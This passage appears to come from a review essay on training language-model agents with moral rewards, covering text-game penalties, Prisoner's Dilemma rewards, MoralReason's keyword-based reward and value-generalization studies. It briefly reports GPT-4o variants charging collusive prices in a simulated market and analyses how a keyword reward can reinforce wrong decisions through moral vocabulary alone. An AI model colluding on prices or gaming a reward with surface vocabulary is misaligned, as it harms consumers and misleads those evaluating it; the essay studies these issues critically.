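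The agent, called CALM, uses the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands. A second network estimates each command's Q-value, the points the agent can expect to earn from then on. Hendrycks and colleagues added a classifier trained on everyday moral judgments, which reads the word "I" followed by the command. If the classifier's immorality score exceeds a threshold, the program lowers the Q-value by 10:

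Q′ = Q − 10 × (1 if flagged, 0 if not)

Suppose stealing a wallet has a Q-value of 2.5 and returning it has 0.4. The deduction of 10 lowers the value of stealing to −7.5, so the agent returns the wallet. A deduction this large effectively bans an action, as long as the agent has another option.

The ban changes the agent's choices but not the points it learns from. For comparison, the researchers also put the moral rule into the reward by deducting 0.5 points for each immoral action. This is a step-level reward with a fixed penalty, but each step is a game action instead of a piece of reasoning. They tested both the ban and the penalty with the classifier and with a perfect judge that used the annotations directly.

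| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No moral rule | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The immorality figure adds up the grades of all harmful acts towards others. The ban that used the classifier reduced it by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which is how much higher the original figure is than the new one.) Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for just over half of the reduction. Without them, the figure fell by about a quarter. Still, immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games.

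The moral rule barely affected the agents' progress, which rose in 13 games, fell in 11 and stayed the same in one. But these agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so their scores had little room to fall. The expert routes avoid most unnecessary harm and still score 14.12 for immorality, which suggests that finishing the games requires some immoral acts. A more capable agent under the same rule might get stuck.

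Most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's errors, since the perfect judge cut immorality to 0.13. The classifier was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions, and its input included the command but not the situation. A penalty in the reward can reflect an action's consequences, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an important advantage.

The choice of moral theory affected which harms remained. Replacing the first classifier with one based on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's wellbeing, raised total immorality to 2.44 but reduced harm of the worst grade from 0.054 to 0.040.

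### Moral rewards in repeated games

Later experiments used simpler games and used the moral rule itself as the reward. One reason to do so is that prompting is unreliable. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to behave morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points.

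| Model's move | Opponent's move | Model's points | Utilitarian reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

A second reward is deontological: it judges acts by duties instead of results. It penalizes the model for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and is otherwise zero. Both rewards score single moves and not any reasoning behind them. Tennant and colleagues call the rewards "intrinsic", but a formula computes them from the moves and points in the game, so they are verifiable in the sense used here.

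The model trained on the utilitarian reward did not apply the utilitarian principle in four other games. This may be because, as the table shows, cooperating earns 2 more than defecting under that reward, whatever the opponent does. A model can therefore get the maximum reward by always cooperating, without considering anyone's points, and training on this game alone can't distinguish that habit from the principle.

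The choice of game also mattered in *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 workshop paper. Training with moral rewards on purely numerical public goods games, where several players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not have this effect. The complexity of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

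### MoralReason: dilemmas with an answer for each framework

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) uses written dilemmas instead of games and adds a reward for the reasoning. It starts with 680 scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset in which human annotators disagreed about which of two actions was better. In one, the choice is whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but will soon be able to.

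Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every scenario and chose an action under each of three frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character it shows. In the soldier's case, it chose killing him under utilitarianism and rejected it under the other two. These choices became the answer key, so "correct" here means matching Claude's judgment of what a framework recommends.

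The frameworks disagreed in 171 of the 680 scenarios. An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on examples from all three frameworks to teach it the format, then trained a separate copy for each framework with GRPO, using four responses per prompt. The reward has two parts:

- **The decision.** The response earns 3 for choosing the framework's action, −1 for choosing the other and −3 if the choice is unclear.
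- **The reasoning.** Each word from a list associated with the framework adds 0.3 if it appears in the reasoning, up to a total of 2.

A response with the right decision therefore scores between 3 and 5, and one with the wrong decision scores between −1 and 1. An and Du argue that this prevents superficial alignment, since a response can't make up for a wrong decision by using moral vocabulary.

That is true when the responses in a group make different choices. When all four make the same choice, their rewards differ only because of their vocabulary, and GRPO's scaling turns even a one-word difference into a large advantage. If all four chose wrongly, training would reinforce a wrong decision because the response used more of the framework's words.

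The reward also scores the response as a whole. It counts words in the reasoning without checking whether any step follows from the one before.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained for utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained for deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training for utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score by 0.757, and training for deontology raised the deontological score by 0.450. The paper describes the deontological model's utilitarian score of 0.265 as a drop, but that score rose from 0.207, and only the virtue score fell.

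These scores are not the share of dilemmas in which a model picked the framework's action. An and Du calculate that share, s, for each framework and then convert the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

score of framework f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s / τ)

The constant τ sets how much the formula exaggerates differences between frameworks. With τ = 0.1, a model that agreed with virtue ethics in 60% of cases and with each of the others in 50% would score 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, almost exactly the starting scores. The model's apparent preference for virtue ethics could therefore come from about five of the 50 test cases. Because the scores add up to 1, a gain for one framework also lowers at least one of the others.

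The gains are also probably somewhat inflated, because An and Du report the best score reached at any point in training and use the test cases to pick that point. The deontological score peaked at update 75 of 150 and then declined. The utilitarian score was highest at the end of training, which makes that result more convincing. The test scenarios were new to the models but came from the same dataset as the training scenarios, so the results show transfer only to similar dilemmas.

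### Why virtue ethics did not improve

The virtue score fell during training and never exceeded its starting value. An and Du think the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, so the reward could add little. But the score had room to rise from 0.586, since the utilitarian model reached 0.964, and a lack of room to improve would explain a flat score better than a falling one.

The reward is another possible explanation. A model that already tends to choose the virtuous action will produce more groups in which all four responses choose it, and in those groups only the keywords affect training. Virtue ethics may also be a poor fit for a reward based on picking one of two actions, because it is mainly about character and motive, and people can make the same choice out of courage or vanity.

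The scoring formula could also hide an improvement. If the model chose the virtuous action more often but its agreement with deontology rose even more, its virtue score would fall. None of the runs distinguish between these explanations, but publishing the agreement rates would test the last one.

### Rewarding good arguments instead of right answers

A developer who doesn't want to decide which answers are correct can reward the quality of the argument instead. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) takes this approach with the model judging its own arguments, so it is the closest of these experiments to an intrinsic value reward.

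The 156 dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic solver checked an encoded version of each to confirm that either duty could be met, but not both. Given a dilemma and one of five ethical frameworks, Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments. It then compared all 28 pairs of arguments, once in each order, and these 56 judgments determined the rewards. If the preferred argument changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training adjusted only the visible answers, not the reasoning traces.

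| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that change with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model's verdicts were more consistent but no better. It used more words like "must" and "should", which its own judgments had favored, and fewer words that introduce reasons, such as "because". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt.

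The judge had seemed sound. On arguments written by people, when it preferred the same argument whichever order the two were shown in, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time. This is evidence that it recognizes arguments people like, but those arguments may not reach correct moral conclusions. The experiment covers one model size with one run per setup, although two variants of the method showed the same split between steadiness and accuracy.

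### Missing tests of mathematics and coding

An and Du, Tennant and colleagues, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report no mathematics or coding scores in their main results, so the effect of their value training on general reasoning is unknown. The drop in fable accuracy is a warning sign, but matching a fable to its moral is a very different task from solving equations.

These experiments also differ from the earlier ones in having no second goal for the moral objective to interfere with. Choosing the framework's action is the whole task in MoralReason, whereas the moral rule in Jiminy Cricket restrains an agent that is trying to earn points.

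*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studies values and coding in the opposite direction, starting with a model that has already learned compassion and measuring how much of it survives later training. GRPO eroded compassion more than supervised fine-tuning did, even though it used less than a third as much data. In English, coding data did less damage than general helpfulness data, but this difference disappeared on a multilingual test. A model that is taught values first and reasoning second may therefore lose some of those values, even if its reasoning is unharmed.

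### Disagreement over the standard

People also disagree about safety labels, but most would agree that a recipe for poisoning someone's food is harmful. An and Du chose their dilemmas because annotators disagreed about them. More labels would not resolve this, because the annotators disagree about the standard itself, not just how to apply it. A limit on violations has the same problem. If the limit is 2% unethical answers, a utilitarian and a Kantian would count different answers toward it.

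Rewarding one value can also change others in ways that are hard to predict. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66. Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) adds that two training methods can produce similar gains on the intended value but very different changes in the rest.

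### One stated framework or several

The main argument for choosing one framework is that other people can inspect it. Tennant and colleagues favor writing values into the reward because ordinary preference data leave them implicit. When the framework is stated, critics can object to its principle or show that the model doesn't follow it.

Training a model on a stated framework can also produce distinctive behavior outside the training tasks. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to make one version of GPT-4o self-interested and another partly Kantian, meaning that it also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In a simulated market with two sellers, every version charged more than the competitive price when prompts encouraged collusion, but the Kantian version charged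 the least. When prompts encouraged competition, the Kantian version charged well below the competitive price.

However, any error in the framework becomes a consistent error in the model. A model trained to kill the wounded soldier because of the likely consequences may apply the same reasoning to other helpless people. An and Du tested their models only on dilemmas where the frameworks disagree, so their results do not show whether the utilitarian model still rejects actions that all three frameworks oppose.

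One argument for using several frameworks is that users hold different values. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, each with a reward for one value, such as care, fairness or loyalty. For the copy trained on care, the average probability that an answer respected the value rose from 74.7% to 96.7%, according to the classifier that had supplied the reward. A sixth model combines the five answers according to the user's moral profile. This keeps the values separate and lets users choose, but it requires running six large models. The combined answers were evaluated by how closely their wording matched reference answers, which is a weak measure of moral quality.

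*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no need for a training method that preserves variety, even though moral reasoning can draw on several frameworks. The study used a small model to score moral reasoning against detailed checklists written by people. On everyday dilemmas, the best method that only maximizes reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67, while a method designed to find varied solutions reached 0.60. High-scoring moral answers were also more alike than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems, but responses that satisfy the same checklist are likely to resemble each other. The result is about how to maximize a given standard and doesn't settle which standard to use.

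The two positions may be easier to reconcile for a constraint than for a complete moral outlook. In An and Du's data, all three frameworks chose the same action in 509 of the 680 scenarios, about 75%, even though human annotators had found these cases ambiguous. A developer could penalize only the actions that every framework rejects and give no moral reward in the other 171 cases. Jiminy Cricket's annotators followed a broader rule, marking an event if it was significant under any one of five moral traditions. In the 171 disputed dilemmas, penalizing whatever any framework rejects would penalize both options equally and give the model no guidance.

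The narrower rule relies on agreement among three Western frameworks that a single model applied. People from other traditions, or philosophers applying the same three frameworks, might agree on fewer cases.
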